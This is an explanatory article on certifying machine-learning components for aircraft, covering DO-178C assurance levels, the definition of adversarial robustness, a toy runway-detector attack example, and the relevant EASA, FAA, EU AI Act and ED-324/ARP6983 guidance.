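# Adversarial robustness of machine-learning components in aviation safety certification

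## How airborne software is certified, and what an adversarial input is

Certification is the process by which an aviation authority determines whether an aircraft design is safe enough to fly. The authority is the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) in Europe and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States. The company seeking approval, called the applicant, supplies the evidence. Much of this evidence concerns software, because software helps fly, navigate and monitor every modern airliner.

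Programmers wrote nearly all airborne software line by line. Manufacturers now want to add machine-learning (ML) components, whose behaviour comes from data. These are usually neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic. A training algorithm adjusts the constants in the arithmetic, called weights, on many examples until the network produces the right outputs. Engineers then freeze the weights before approval. *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, 2022) lists possible uses, including spotting debris on a runway, avoiding collisions and recognising the speech of air traffic controllers.

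A neural network can do well on every ordinary test and still give a wrong answer when someone makes a small, carefully chosen change to its input. The altered input is called an adversarial input. Adversarial robustness means that no allowed change to the input makes the output unacceptable. Research on adversarial inputs developed separately from aviation's software assurance methods, and a certifier judging an ML component needs both.

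### From the aircraft to a design assurance level

A safety assessment begins well before anyone writes code. Safety engineers follow ARP4761, a guideline from the engineering society SAE International, to list the aircraft's functions and work out what would happen if each one failed. Rushby (2011) points out in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* that a function can fail by stopping, by working incorrectly, or by doing something unintended. The last two are often more serious than the first.

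Take an altitude alert, which warns the crew when the aircraft strays from the altitude they selected. It can stay silent when it ought to sound, or sound for no reason. Each such failure, together with its effect on the aircraft and the people aboard, is a failure condition. In the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the agency's guidance for large aeroplanes, failure conditions fall into five classes from "no safety effect" to "catastrophic". Suppose the safety team decides that an undetected loss of the alert would significantly reduce safety margins, since only the crew's own scan of the altimeter and the controller on the ground would then catch a deviation. That makes it a major failure condition. (The choice is an illustration; a real team would argue it out for a particular aircraft.)

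The class then determines how often the condition may occur and how much assurance the software needs. For a major condition, the target is about one occurrence in 100,000 flight hours. According to the engineering-software vendor Ansys, engineers determine the software's design assurance level (DAL) using ARP4754B, SAE's companion guideline on developing aircraft and systems. The level here is C. It depends on the consequences of failure, not on how hard the code was to write. The same code might need level A in a system that steers the aircraft.

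Each level has a list of objectives in DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software. An objective is a result the applicant must show. The table combines the FAA's targets with the objective counts from *Beyond Tradition* (2023), a study of software development methods under the standard.

| Failure condition | Effect | Target per flight hour | DAL | Objectives | Of these, verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
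| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually loss of the aeroplane | 10⁻⁹ or less | A | 71 | 43 |
| Hazardous | Large reduction in safety margins, or a few people seriously hurt or killed | 10⁻⁷ or less | B | 69 | 41 |
| Major | Significant reduction in safety margins | 10⁻⁵ or less | C | 62 | 34 |
| Minor | Slight reduction in safety margins | 10⁻³ or less, with no calculation required | D | 26 | 9 |
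| No safety effect | Inconvenience at most | None | E | None | None |

Levels A and B differ by only two objectives. Part of the extra rigour at the higher levels comes from requiring someone independent of the development team for more of the objectives.

Rushby derives the figure of one in a billion from a fleet of 100 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, or about ten million hours in total. If each aircraft has ten systems with ten potentially catastrophic failure conditions apiece, each of those 100 conditions must have a probability of around 10⁻⁹ per hour for none to be likely in the life of the fleet. Modern fleets are far larger and fly more, but the figure has not changed. Under a second rule, a single failure must never be enough to cause a catastrophe, however improbable that failure is calculated to be.

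Such targets suit parts that break, such as valves and power supplies, because engineers know roughly how often they fail and can combine those rates. A programming error, by contrast, is in the code from the first flight and takes effect whenever an input triggers it. DO-178C therefore assigns no failure probability to software, and nobody could run tests long enough to confirm a probability of one in a billion. The FAA accepts development assurance instead, because complex systems have too many states to test exhaustively. Development assurance is planned, systematic work to find and correct errors in requirements, design and implementation, with more rigour where failure would do more harm.

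### What the applicant shows under DO-178C

The industry bodies RTCA, in the United States, and EUROCAE, in Europe, jointly publish the standard, and the European edition is numbered ED-12C. *Explicate ’78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018), a NASA study for the FAA, dates the first version to 1982 and the completion of the current one to November 2011. The standard is an accepted method, but applicants may propose another. According to EASA's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178*, applicants who use the standard should satisfy every objective for the assigned level, though they may propose their own activities for doing so if the authority agrees.

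The altitude alert is small enough to show what the work consists of. Its software requirements might read:

- R1: if the measured altitude differs from the selected altitude by more than 300 feet, sound the alert.
- R2: if the difference is 300 feet or less, stay quiet.
- R3: if the altitude data are invalid, or lie outside the range from −2,000 to 60,000 feet, show a failure flag.

A programmer turns them into ten lines:

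```
1   function altitude_alert(selected, measured, valid):
2       if not valid:
3           return FAILURE_FLAG
4       if measured < -2000 or measured > 60000:
5           return FAILURE_FLAG
6       deviation = abs(measured - selected)
7       if deviation > 300:
8           return ALERT
9       else:
10          return QUIET
```

**Traceability** is the written link between requirements and code, and it runs in both directions. R3 is linked to lines 2 to 5 and to the tests that exercise them, so a reviewer can see that nobody forgot it. Every line is also linked back to a requirement, so that the applicant can justify it (Vidot, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021, *Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning*). Suppose the programmer had left in a line, used for bench testing, that mutes the alert below 500 feet. No requirement calls for it. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness*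 (Zietsman, 2026) notes that such extraneous code counts against the applicant even if it works perfectly.

Testers then derive tests and their expected results from the requirements, not from the code. In normal-range tests with 10,000 feet selected, for example, a measured altitude of 10,300 feet must not trigger the alert, but 10,301 or 9,699 feet must.

Robustness tests feed the software abnormal inputs. The FAA's *DO-178B/C Differences Tool* (2014), a guide for the agency's engineers, gives their purpose as showing that the code can "respond correctly to abnormal inputs and conditions". For example, an altitude of 70,000 feet must raise the failure flag. A harder test sends "not a number", the special value that computers produce after an impossible calculation such as zero divided by zero, while the data are still marked valid. In most programming languages, any greater-than or less-than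 comparison with that value is false. Line 4 therefore lets it through, line 7 finds no deviation above 300, and the function returns QUIET. The test has found an error in the ten lines that would disable the alert without the crew knowing.

Engineers check the requirements-based tests by measuring **structural coverage**, which is how much of the code the tests execute. At level C, the tests must execute every statement, which takes four tests here, one for each `return`. At level B, they must also make every decision come out both true and false. Level A adds modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which requires the tests to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own.

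Line 4 shows the difference. Tests at 10,000 and 70,000 feet make its decision come out both ways, which is enough for level B. If the programmer had typed −20,000 for −2,000, those tests would miss it. MC/DC exposes a gap, because the first condition was never true, and the gap sends the tester back to R3. A test at −2,001 feet then catches the typing error. Testers may not close the gap with just any input that reaches the line, since every test that counts towards coverage must trace to a requirement. Rushby sees two further benefits in this rule. It forces people to write requirements about as detailed as the code's own branches, and it brings to light code that no requirement can reach. (For a neural network the measure is nearly empty, as Dmitriev and colleagues observe, because one randomly picked input can run all of its code.)

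Holloway and Graydon reconstructed the standard's unstated argument for why following it should make an aircraft safe. At level D, the argument rests on the claims that the software requirements faithfully refine the system requirements and that the finished code satisfies the software requirements, even in abnormal conditions. The standard leaves safety itself to the separate assessment that produced the system requirements. Holloway and Graydon also found that the standard and its supporting documents often don't explain why a set of objectives should be enough.

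The safety assessment yields a tolerable rate of failure, but the certification objectives concern correctness, and a higher assurance level only adds more objectives. Rushby calls this a conundrum. One answer is that more assurance raises the probability that the software is perfect, meaning that it will never cause a safety failure however long it flies. Perfection is a stronger property than correctness, because correct software need only match its written requirements, which may be wrong. When Rushby wrote, in 2011, nobody had attributed a crash in passenger service to software error. In each of the Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, the flight-control software acted as specified when it pushed the nose down in response to readings from a single faulty sensor.

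### Local robustness as a formula

Write x for an input, for instance a camera image as a list of pixel values, and f(x) for the component's output. The component is locally robust at x if

> for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε, the output f(x′) is acceptable.

The double bars denote a norm, which measures the size of the difference between two inputs as a single number. Epsilon (ε) is the largest size the claim allows. Together they define the perturbation set, which contains all the changes the claim covers.

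How much a component's output may change depends on its job. AVSI's *AFE 87* (2020), a study by an aerospace research cooperative whose project members came from Airbus, Boeing, the FAA and NASA among others, covers two cases. A classifier, which picks a label such as "runway", is robust at x if the label stays the same: f(x + Δ) = f(x) whenever ‖Δ‖ ≤ ε. If a component outputs a number, such as the distance to the runway, that number may change by at most a stated amount δ, so |f(x + Δ) − f(x)| ≤ δ. Choosing δ takes some thought, because a component that never reacted to its input would pass with δ = 0 but be useless.

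Both versions compare the component's outputs only with each other, not with the correct answer. A classifier that labels a taxiway as a runway, and keeps that label under every small change to the input, is robust by this definition, so the applicant must show separately that f(x) was right. A useful classifier also can't be robust everywhere, as AVSI also explains, because it has to switch labels somewhere, and at the border between two labels even a tiny change can switch the output. Local robustness is therefore a claim about particular inputs, and a component may have it at a thousand test images but lack it at the next.

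The norm matters as much as ε. Under the maximum norm, L∞, the size of a change is the largest change to any one pixel. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, ε = 0.02 allows every pixel to change by up to 0.02 at once. The Euclidean norm, L2, is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. Changing 10,000 pixels by 0.02 each gives an L2 size of 2, and so does turning four pixels from black to white. An L2 bound of 2 therefore allows both changes, although a person would hardly notice the first and could point to the second.

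### How tiny changes add up

A toy runway detector shows where adversarial inputs come from. It looks at a patch of 100 by 100 pixels, multiplies each of the 10,000 brightness values by a weight, adds up the products and a constant b, and reports a runway if the total is above zero:

> s(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₀₀₀₀x₁₀₀₀₀ + b

Suppose half the weights are +0.01 and the other half are −0.01, and a picture of a runway scores +1. None of its pixels is completely black or completely white, so each can be made brighter or darker.

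An attacker who knows the weights darkens every pixel that has a positive weight by 0.02 and brightens every other pixel by the same amount. On an ordinary camera with brightness values from 0 to 255, that is about five steps. Each change lowers the score by only 0.02 × 0.01 = 0.0002, but together the 10,000 changes lower it by 2, from +1 to −1, and the detector no longer reports a runway. On a patch of four pixels, the same method would lower the score by only 0.0008.

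For any linear classifier, the worst change under the maximum norm shifts the score by ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values. That sum is 100 here, so the detector is robust at this picture exactly when ε is below 0.01. Neural networks are not linear, so this sum can't determine their robustness. But many are almost linear over short distances, and an attacker can calculate which way to change each pixel. AVSI reproduces a case in which a barely visible change turned a correct "butterfly" label into "hook" or "claw".

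If sensor noise instead changes every pixel by 0.02, with each change independent and equally likely to be up or down, most of the changes cancel. The score typically moves by about 0.02, a hundredth of what the attacker achieved, and Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability theory, puts the chance that the detector misses the runway below one in 10⁵⁰⁰. The toy detector therefore far exceeds the safety target for catastrophic failures under this kind of noise, but anyone who knows its weights can make it fail on the first attempt.

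### Threat models

How much an adversarial input matters depends on who could produce it. A threat model describes what the attacker knows, can change and wants. A white-box attacker knows the component's internals, including its weights. A black-box attacker can only send inputs and observe the outputs, or must guess from similar components. AVSI considers white-box attacks more dangerous and warns that open-source software and public training data give attackers part of that knowledge. An attacker may want any wrong output or a specific one, such as mistaking a road for a runway.

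Attacks also differ in timing. An attacker can corrupt the training data (poisoning) or alter the input to a finished component (evasion). Freezing the weights before approval protects against poisoning in service but not during development, and it does not protect against evasion.

A digital attacker changes the numbers that reach the component, pixel by pixel, as in the toy example. On an aircraft this requires access to the camera, the data link or the computer, and someone with that access could often do worse things more easily. A physical attacker changes the scene instead, for instance with paint or a patterned sheet beside the runway, without having to touch the aircraft. This is harder in one respect, because the pattern has to keep working as distance, angle and light change during an approach. But the pattern does not have to be faint. A white sheet on dark ground changes some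 pixels by nearly the whole brightness scale, so a guarantee for ε = 0.02 under the maximum norm does not cover it.

Deliberate attacks also fit awkwardly into the safety assessment. Under FAA guidance, safety engineers consider external events such as gusts, lightning and bird strikes, but the definition of an external event excludes sabotage and similar intentional acts. Separate documents on airworthiness security, including DO-326 and DO-356, cover intentional interference.

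### Noise, weather and unfamiliar conditions

Writers on certification do not always distinguish adversarial inputs from other inputs that cause problems. Vidot and colleagues include noise, corner cases and sensor malfunctions under adversarial robustness. AVSI distinguishes deliberate changes from natural ones but argues that the source of a change is largely irrelevant, because a system that is too sensitive to its input is unsafe whatever causes the variation.

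This is partly right, because a proof that covers every change up to ε also covers the accidental ones. But the toy detector shows that tolerating noise does not imply withstanding an attack, since it handles independent noise very well and still fails on a chosen change. That failure is also almost no guide to how often noise would produce the same change. EASA uses a separate term, stability, for tolerance of small everyday fluctuations.

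Fog greys a whole region of the image at once, so its effects on neighbouring pixels do not cancel as independent random errors would, and the shift may happen to line up with the model's weights. Unlike an adversarial input, fog is not chosen to cause an error, but the change it makes can be far larger than any ε that a robustness claim would cover. Engineers deal with bad weather through the operational design domain (ODD), the stated range of conditions in which the component is meant to work. If light fog is inside the ODD, the component must cope with it, and the applicant needs data from foggy approaches. If snow on the runway is outside the ODD, the component is no longer expected to give a correct answer, and the problem is instead to detect the snow.

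An adversarial input may lie well inside the ODD. The altered picture that made the toy detector fail still shows the same runway in the same weather and light, so it would pass any check on those conditions. It would also pass a range check like the one in line 4 of the altitude alert, because every pixel value is within the allowed range.

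## What aviation authorities and standards groups ask for

No aviation rule now in force in Europe or the United States deals specifically with ML components, so applicants have to work out what to show about adversarial inputs from guidance, proposals and drafts. The most detailed is *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* (Concept Paper Issue 2), which EASA published in March 2024. Level 1 AI assists a person, for instance by pointing out the runway to a pilot. Level 2 AI works in a team with a person and may decide or act under that person's oversight.

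The Concept Paper is not binding. EASA calls it a first set of usable objectives and warns that following it does not guarantee approval. It can still matter in a particular project, because EASA can refer to it in a Certification Review Item, which the agency uses to settle questions the existing rules leave open. Each objective states what "the applicant should" do. Most come with an "anticipated" means of compliance, which is EASA's current idea of what would satisfy the objective. Some objectives are relaxed for less critical components.

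### Stability and robustness in Concept Paper Issue 2

The LM objectives concern the learning process. Under **LM-02**, the applicant writes down the training requirements before training starts, including the learning algorithm, the expected performance, and "model robustness and stability metrics and acceptable levels". For the toy runway detector, the metric might be the share of test pictures on which no change of up to 0.02 per pixel makes the detector miss the runway, and the acceptable level might be 99%.

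EASA prescribes neither the metric nor the level, because both depend on what the component is for. For stability, it says the perturbations should be representative of the operational design domain (ODD), which an engineer can follow by measuring how noisy the camera is. EASA gives no instruction about their size for robustness, and measuring the camera would not help, because the size of an attacker's change does not depend on the weather or the sensor. The applicant has to choose a perturbation set and persuade EASA that it is large enough.

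Five later objectives cover the verification itself. Some apply to the trained model, the network at the end of training, and others apply to the inference model, the version that engineers convert to run on the aircraft's computer.

| Objective | What the applicant examines | Changes in EASA's anticipated means of compliance |
|---|---|---|
| LM-11 | Stability of the learning algorithm | Replaced, noisy or mislabelled training data; different random starting weights |
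| LM-12 | Stability of the trained model | Fluctuations in the input, such as sensor noise, across the whole ODD |
| LM-13 | Robustness of the trained model | Rare conditions inside the ODD, such as snow or fog; inputs from outside the ODD; "adversarial" test cases |
| IMP-09 | Stability of the inference model | As for LM-12 |
| IMP-10 | Robustness of the inference model | Rare conditions inside the ODD; inputs from outside the ODD |

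**LM-11** concerns whether training gives a repeatable result. An engineer could train the runway detector ten times, each time with different starting weights and a few pictures swapped, then compare the results. If the ten detectors disagree on many test pictures, the behaviour of the one installed in the aircraft depends partly on chance. This analysis covers accidental faults in the training data, not deliberate corruption.

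**LM-12** covers ordinary fluctuations in the finished network's input. The applicant has to check them throughout the ODD, including edge cases, where one operating condition has a rare value, and corner cases, where several do at once. The toy detector would do very well on this check because it tolerates independent noise.

Adversarial inputs fall under **LM-13**, which calls for verification of robustness "in adverse conditions". EASA describes adversarial test cases as "cases that are not based on the requirements" but that may affect the component's expected behaviour. This description is broader than the usual meaning of an adversarial input, because it includes any odd input a tester thinks of as well as tiny changes calculated from the network's weights.

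In its suggestions for LM-13, EASA describes formal methods, meaning mathematical proof, as promising but limited for now to local evaluations, which cover only the neighbourhood of particular inputs. It also suggests optimisation tools that mimic an attacker. With mixed-integer linear programming, for instance, a tester writes the network's arithmetic as a set of constraints and has a solver search for an allowed change to an input that produces a wrong label. The applicant can then add the inputs found this way to the training data and retrain the network to make it more robust.

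Retraining the network, as that last suggestion requires, changes its weights, so the earlier results no longer apply to it. EASA also notes that going back to an earlier step may invalidate the test data, in which case the applicant needs a new, independent test set.

In LM-13, EASA does not specify how many adversarial tests are enough, how strong the simulated attacker must be, or what should happen when an attack succeeds, which leaves these points to negotiation. An applicant could run one weak attack on a few images, document the result and argue that it had met the objective, unless it had set itself a stricter level under LM-02. EASA's list for confirming that verification is complete (LM-16) includes coverage of the whole ODD for stability but not for robustness. The agency expected to refine LM-13 with results from MLEAP, a European research project on approving ML applications.

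The table also shows that adversarial test cases appear under LM-13, for the network in the laboratory, but not under IMP-10, for the network on the aircraft. Converting the network for the aircraft may change its arithmetic, for example from floating-point to fixed-point numbers, and small rounding differences can alter which inputs fool it. IMP-06 partly addresses this by having the applicant list the properties that conversion must preserve and verify that they were preserved. This covers adversarial robustness only if the applicant lists it, which EASA does not tell applicants to do.

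The gap is wider for a model bought ready-made. If a manufacturer buys a network that the supplier has already converted and verified on its target platform, EASA drops LM-02 and LM-13 and keeps IMP-10, so none of the remaining robustness objectives mentions adversarial tests. This exemption is awkward because anyone else can buy the same product and study it, and if its weights are public, any attacker can use white-box methods.

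### Attacks as an information security risk

The Concept Paper also addresses adversarial inputs through information security. In 2020 EASA amended its certification specifications for large aeroplanes and rotorcraft to require applicants to assess and control safety risks from information security threats. These threats include "intentional unauthorised electronic interaction", such as sending forged data to an aircraft system.

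EASA sets out an acceptable means of compliance (AMC) in AMC 20-42, *Airworthiness information security risk assessment*. It recognises two industry standards, DO-326A (published in Europe as ED-202A), which covers the airworthiness security process, and DO-356A, which describes methods for carrying out that process. The applicant identifies the risks, reduces them to an acceptable level and verifies that the protections work. EASA also applies AMC 20-42 to airborne ML components, with three additional objectives.

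Under **IS-01**, the applicant identifies security risks that could affect safety, including threats specific to ML. EASA names evasion, poisoning and the oracle attack, in which someone feeds the model crafted inputs and studies the outputs.

EASA includes oracle attacks because they can give an attacker the knowledge needed for evasion or poisoning, or for copying the model, although they do not harm a flight by themselves. Someone with a second-hand unit on a workbench could carry one out without time pressure.

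Under **IS-02**, the applicant documents how it will deal with these risks. EASA points to a list of ML-specific protections from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and says that some of them seem to match EASA's own learning objectives. Under **IS-03**, the applicant verifies that the protections work. For poisoning, EASA gives the example of STRIP, which lays other images over an input and checks whether the network's output changes. If the label stays the same however much the picture changes, the network may be reacting to a hidden trigger that an attacker planted in the training data. For evasion, EASA refers the applicant to the adversarial tests of LM-13.

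This cross-reference joins the two routes. Suppose the security team for the runway detector considers an attacker who can alter images between the camera and the computer. The team finds that this could cause the detector to miss a runway. It proposes authenticating the image data, so that the computer rejects forged images, and making the network harder to fool. The team can verify the first protection with ordinary security tests that don't involve the network. Evidence for the second would come from LM-13, so it would be only as good as the perturbation set and attacks the applicant chose there.

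Authentication does not protect against a patterned sheet beside the runway, because the camera accurately records a scene that someone has tampered with. The security process does not clearly cover such a sheet either, since DO-326A's definition of unauthorised electronic interaction excludes physical attacks. Applicants can include patterned sheets in their tests under LM-13, but EASA does not specifically ask for them.

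Poisoning would normally happen before the aircraft exists, at the manufacturer or one of its data suppliers. EASA therefore also refers to newer EU rules on how aviation organisations manage their own information security. The rules for design and production companies have applied since October 2025.

EASA warns that the field still lacks generally accepted protections with proven effectiveness in every case. It expects that the protection of an ML component may weaken faster than that of conventional equipment, as attackers learn new methods. Designers should therefore aim for systems that fail safely even under an unforeseen attack.

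### NPA 2025-07 and Proposed Issue 3

EASA began turning its guidance into rules with rulemaking task RMT.0742. The terms of reference, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, name Concept Paper Issue 2 as the basis for the work, so the task starts from its LM and IS objectives. In the first two of the task's four parts, EASA drafts a general framework and the means of compliance for it. It then adapts the rules for the aviation domains that the EU's AI Act singles out, and finally those for other domains, such as aerodromes.

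The first two parts produced Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, which EASA published on 10 November 2025. The Czech Civil Aviation Authority's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025) gives its full title as *Detailed specifications and associated acceptable means of compliance and guidance material: Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*. Like Issue 2, the proposal covers AI that assists people or works with them.

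Unlike Issue 2, which gives applicants early notice of what EASA might expect, the NPA contains draft specifications that would become part of the regulatory framework. EASA presents them as its response to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The framework is meant to cover every aviation sector, while DO-178C covers only airborne software. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, a trade-press account, lists technical robustness among the framework's main elements, alongside explainability, risk mitigation and human oversight. EASA told Halldale that it would classify AI systems by how much authority they have, and would also use safety impact to adjust the assurance requirements, as it does for conventional systems.

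EASA opened the consultation for three months, but comments did not close until March 2026. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that in September EASA's rulemaking system listed the proposal as awaiting responses to those comments. The second proposal, which will apply the framework to individual domains, had not yet been published. Aircraft manufacturers have the most reason to wait for it, because it will connect the general framework to the rules under which EASA certifies aircraft. The terms of reference list the regulations EASA intends to amend, including the one on initial airworthiness and one on information security, so both of the ways Issue 2 deals with adversarial inputs could change.

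Meanwhile EASA extended its guidance. On 3 June 2026 it released Proposed Issue 3 of the Concept Paper, the last one planned under its current AI roadmap. EASA (2026) took comments until 12 August and still labels the document "proposed", so Issue 2 remains the latest settled version. The new issue widens the scope in two directions:

- It adds two kinds of AI. One is reinforcement learning, in which a component learns by trial and error which actions bring a reward. The other is symbolic AI, which works from explicit rules and logic.
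- It also covers Level 3 AI, or advanced automation, where the human user may be in another place or not present at all.

Both additions make adversarial robustness more important. A pilot who can see the runway may notice that a Level 1 system has failed to detect it, but with a Level 3 system there may be nobody able to notice. When a component trained by reinforcement learning controls a vehicle, its actions affect its later inputs, so one altered input can affect a series of decisions.

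The division between robustness and security has continued beyond 2024. In September 2026, EASA (2026) gave the aviation authorities of Asia and the Pacific a list of questions to ask about AI systems. The list puts robustness under AI assurance, where authorities should ask how the applicant verified the model's "generalisation and robustness properties". It puts cyber threats under operational monitoring, together with misuse and unexpected behaviour after deployment.

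### How the EU AI Act reaches aviation

The AI Act, in force since August 2024, is the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. Its Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and covers attacks separately from errors and faults. For attacks, it calls, "where appropriate", for measures against data poisoning and against adversarial examples, which it defines as inputs designed to cause the model to make a mistake. Unlike the Concept Paper, the Act is binding law, but it does not specify how large a change a system must withstand or how to measure this.

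Article 15 of the Act affects aircraft manufacturers indirectly, through Article 108, which amends the Basic Regulation, the EU's main aviation safety law. When the European Commission adopts rules on airworthiness, air traffic management or unmanned aircraft that concern AI safety components, it must now take the Act's high-risk requirements, including Article 15, into account. This applies to the rules that EASA is drafting under RMT.0742.

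"Take into account" is a weaker duty than "apply". EASA may express the requirement in aviation terms, for example by building on LM-13 and the IS objectives, and Article 15 does not require it to choose a particular test or proof. An aviation rule that did not address adversarial examples at all would be hard to reconcile with Article 108, but one that required only proportionate measures against them would probably be enough.

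Technical standards are supposed to make the Act's broad terms concrete. The draft European standard *prEN 18282*, on the cybersecurity of high-risk AI systems, covers organisational and technical measures throughout a system's life. Its published scope repeats Article 15's list almost word for word, including the qualification "where appropriate". EASA follows the European standards bodies' work on AI, but a general cybersecurity standard is unlikely to specify which perturbation set suits a camera used on final approach.

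In 2026 the EU changed the Act's timetable through an amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. Under the timetable the European Commission gave in late 2025, the high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026 for some systems and 2 August 2027 for others. The amending law appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026 and entered into force three days later, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' notice *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026).

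According to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an online guide to the amended Act, the law delayed the duties for high-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, by 16 months, to December 2027. It delayed the duties for AI in regulated products, which fall under Annex I, by 12 months, to August 2028.

The delay affects aviation less than most industries, because Article 15's requirement applies to aircraft manufacturers through EASA's own rules, not directly on those dates. Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* shows the agency's current phase, which includes the rulemaking, running until 2027.

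### The joint industry standard, ED-324 / ARP6983

Regulators seldom write detailed engineering methods themselves. EASA and the FAA accept DO-178C for software, and they may also accept ED-324 / ARP6983, the planned counterpart for machine learning, which a joint committee of EUROCAE and SAE International has been developing since 2019. *WG-114*, EUROCAE's page for the European group, lists chairs from Airbus and Thales. It also lists David Redman of AVSI, the research cooperative behind the robustness study *AFE 87*, as document editor.

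SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to an FAA meeting in August 2025, describes the seventh draft of the standard. The unit of assurance is the ML constituent, which consists of one or more models and the data processing needed to run them. The applicant follows a new life cycle for the constituent's requirements, data, training and implementation, while the usual system and safety processes continue above that level. The standard would cover crewed and uncrewed aircraft, as well as air traffic management.

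The first issue has narrow limits:

- The component must learn from labelled examples, a method called supervised learning, and must stop learning before it enters service.
- It may support functions only up to DAL C. If the safety assessment calls for A or B, the applicant cannot use the standard.
- Information security and human factors are out of scope.

The exclusion of information security most directly affects adversarial inputs. EASA's Issue 2 classifies evasion, poisoning and oracle attacks as security risks, which the committee left for later. An applicant who meets every objective in the committee's first issue will still need to address deliberate attacks separately, through AMC 20-42 or an agreement with the authority.

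The draft may still help with robustness more generally, since it is meant to limit unintended behaviour and to have system-level requirements guide performance and data quality. But it describes safety in ML as "synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance". The toy runway detector could meet a demanding threshold and still be open to attack, because a performance threshold covers adversarial inputs only if someone writes a requirement that includes them.

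The committee has begun work on security. In July 2025 the European group approved a security subgroup, whose first tasks were to write a charter and analyze gaps in existing guidance. EUROCAE now lists a separate draft report on information security concerns for AI. The report is an assessment of concerns, not a standard, and a standard could take years to follow, judging by the committee's earlier work. It completed its general statement of concerns about AI around the start of 2021, and the standard meant to address them is still unpublished.

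Sources give different target dates for ED-324 / ARP6983 because the schedule has slipped. In August 2025 the committee was aiming for June 2026. It was working through about 1,800 comments from a first SAE ballot that had ended in April, and had just opened a 45-day EUROCAE consultation. It planned a second ballot for March 2026. EUROCAE now lists the document as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026, the same as for the report on information security. The examples that show applicants how to use the standard were once due in the second quarter of 2026. They are now due in June 2027, as is a study of what the standard lacks for reinforcement learning.

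### The FAA's approach

The FAA has published no counterpart to EASA's numbered objectives. Its main statement is the 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, a plan for the agency's own work. The plan's principles include introducing AI under existing aviation safety requirements, starting with lower-risk uses and learning from them, and relying on industry consensus standards where possible. The FAA also warns against personifying AI, because responsibility for a system should stay with the people who design and operate it.

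The FAA distinguishes *learned* AI, which stops changing after training, from *learning* AI, which keeps changing in service. This matters particularly for evidence of robustness, because results from testing or analysing a learned component still apply to the component that flies. An adversarial test of learning AI may reveal little about the network a few days later. EASA goes further in Issue 2, stating that it will not accept applications that learn in service at this stage. The first issue of ED-324 / ARP6983 also excludes them.

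In the United States, much depends on what the FAA and the applicant agree for each project. When existing airworthiness standards do not adequately cover a novel feature of an aircraft, the FAA can impose special conditions, which are extra requirements for that design. It can also use an issue paper, much like EASA's Certification Review Item, to record how the applicant will show compliance. The FAA long used special conditions to address cyber threats to airliners, and in August 2024 it proposed a general rule on electronic interference similar to EASA's.

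The European document gives applicants much more help than the American one, although *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026), a paper on certifying neural networks, describes both as initial guidance detailing the agencies' requirements for AI. A company seeking European approval for a runway detector can base a plan on Issue 2's mention of "adversarial test cases", though it must choose the attacks and the pass mark itself. In the United States, the same company would have to raise the topic itself and propose a method. The American approach avoids fixing methods in official guidance while research is still changing them, but it makes early agreement with the FAA more important, and two applicants could end up with different tests for similar components.

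A manufacturer that wants to sell an aircraft in both the United States and Europe needs the FAA and EASA to accept its evidence. *FAA, EASA To Streamline Advanced Aviation Approvals* (Ryan, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the two agencies announced regular leadership reviews of their joint work on certification pathways, flight deck automation and data sharing. A common position on ML components is more likely to come through ED-324 / ARP6983, since both agencies look to industry standards for detailed methods. However, the standard's first issue will leave them without a shared method for addressing deliberate attacks.

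## Where the logic of software assurance and the logic of adversarial robustness conflict

DO-178C bases confidence in software on the requirements, reviews and tests used to develop it, and on the links between them. Adversarial robustness is a property of the finished network, and careful development does not guarantee it. The FAA has a related concern about the draft of ED-324 / ARP6983, according to *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, who work for Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace. The agency is concerned that the draft emphasises development processes over evaluation of the system that actually flies.

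### Requirements and unintended functions

Under DO-178C, testers derive every test from a requirement. This works for the altitude alert because its inputs fall into a few classes, and the code treats all inputs in a class alike. A test at 10,301 feet also shows what happens at 10,400 feet, since both readings take the same path through the code. Pictures of runways don't fall into such classes. The toy detector gets one picture right and another wrong, although no pixel differs between them by more than 0.02. No requirement covers that difference, so no tester would look for it.

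Such a failure is arguably an unintended function, like the leftover line of code that mutes the alert below 500 feet. Nobody asked for the detector to respond to a faint pattern of lighter and darker pixels, but training has made it do so. Cofer (2023) takes roughly this view in *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*. He counts large reactions to small disturbances among a network's unintended behaviours, and asks how an applicant could show that training has introduced none.

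The opposing argument is that the detector has failed a requirement it already had. If it must report a runway whenever one is in view within the ODD, that requirement also covers the altered picture. The FAA's terminology supports this argument. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the agency calls a model's output intended behaviour when the input lies inside the ODD and unintended behaviour when it lies outside. Under these definitions, an adversarial input inside the ODD produces intended behaviour with a wrong result.

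If the behaviour an adversarial input triggers is labelled an unintended function, the applicant has to justify or remove it. Labelled as a wrong output, it may instead count against an agreed error rate and be tolerated along with other errors.

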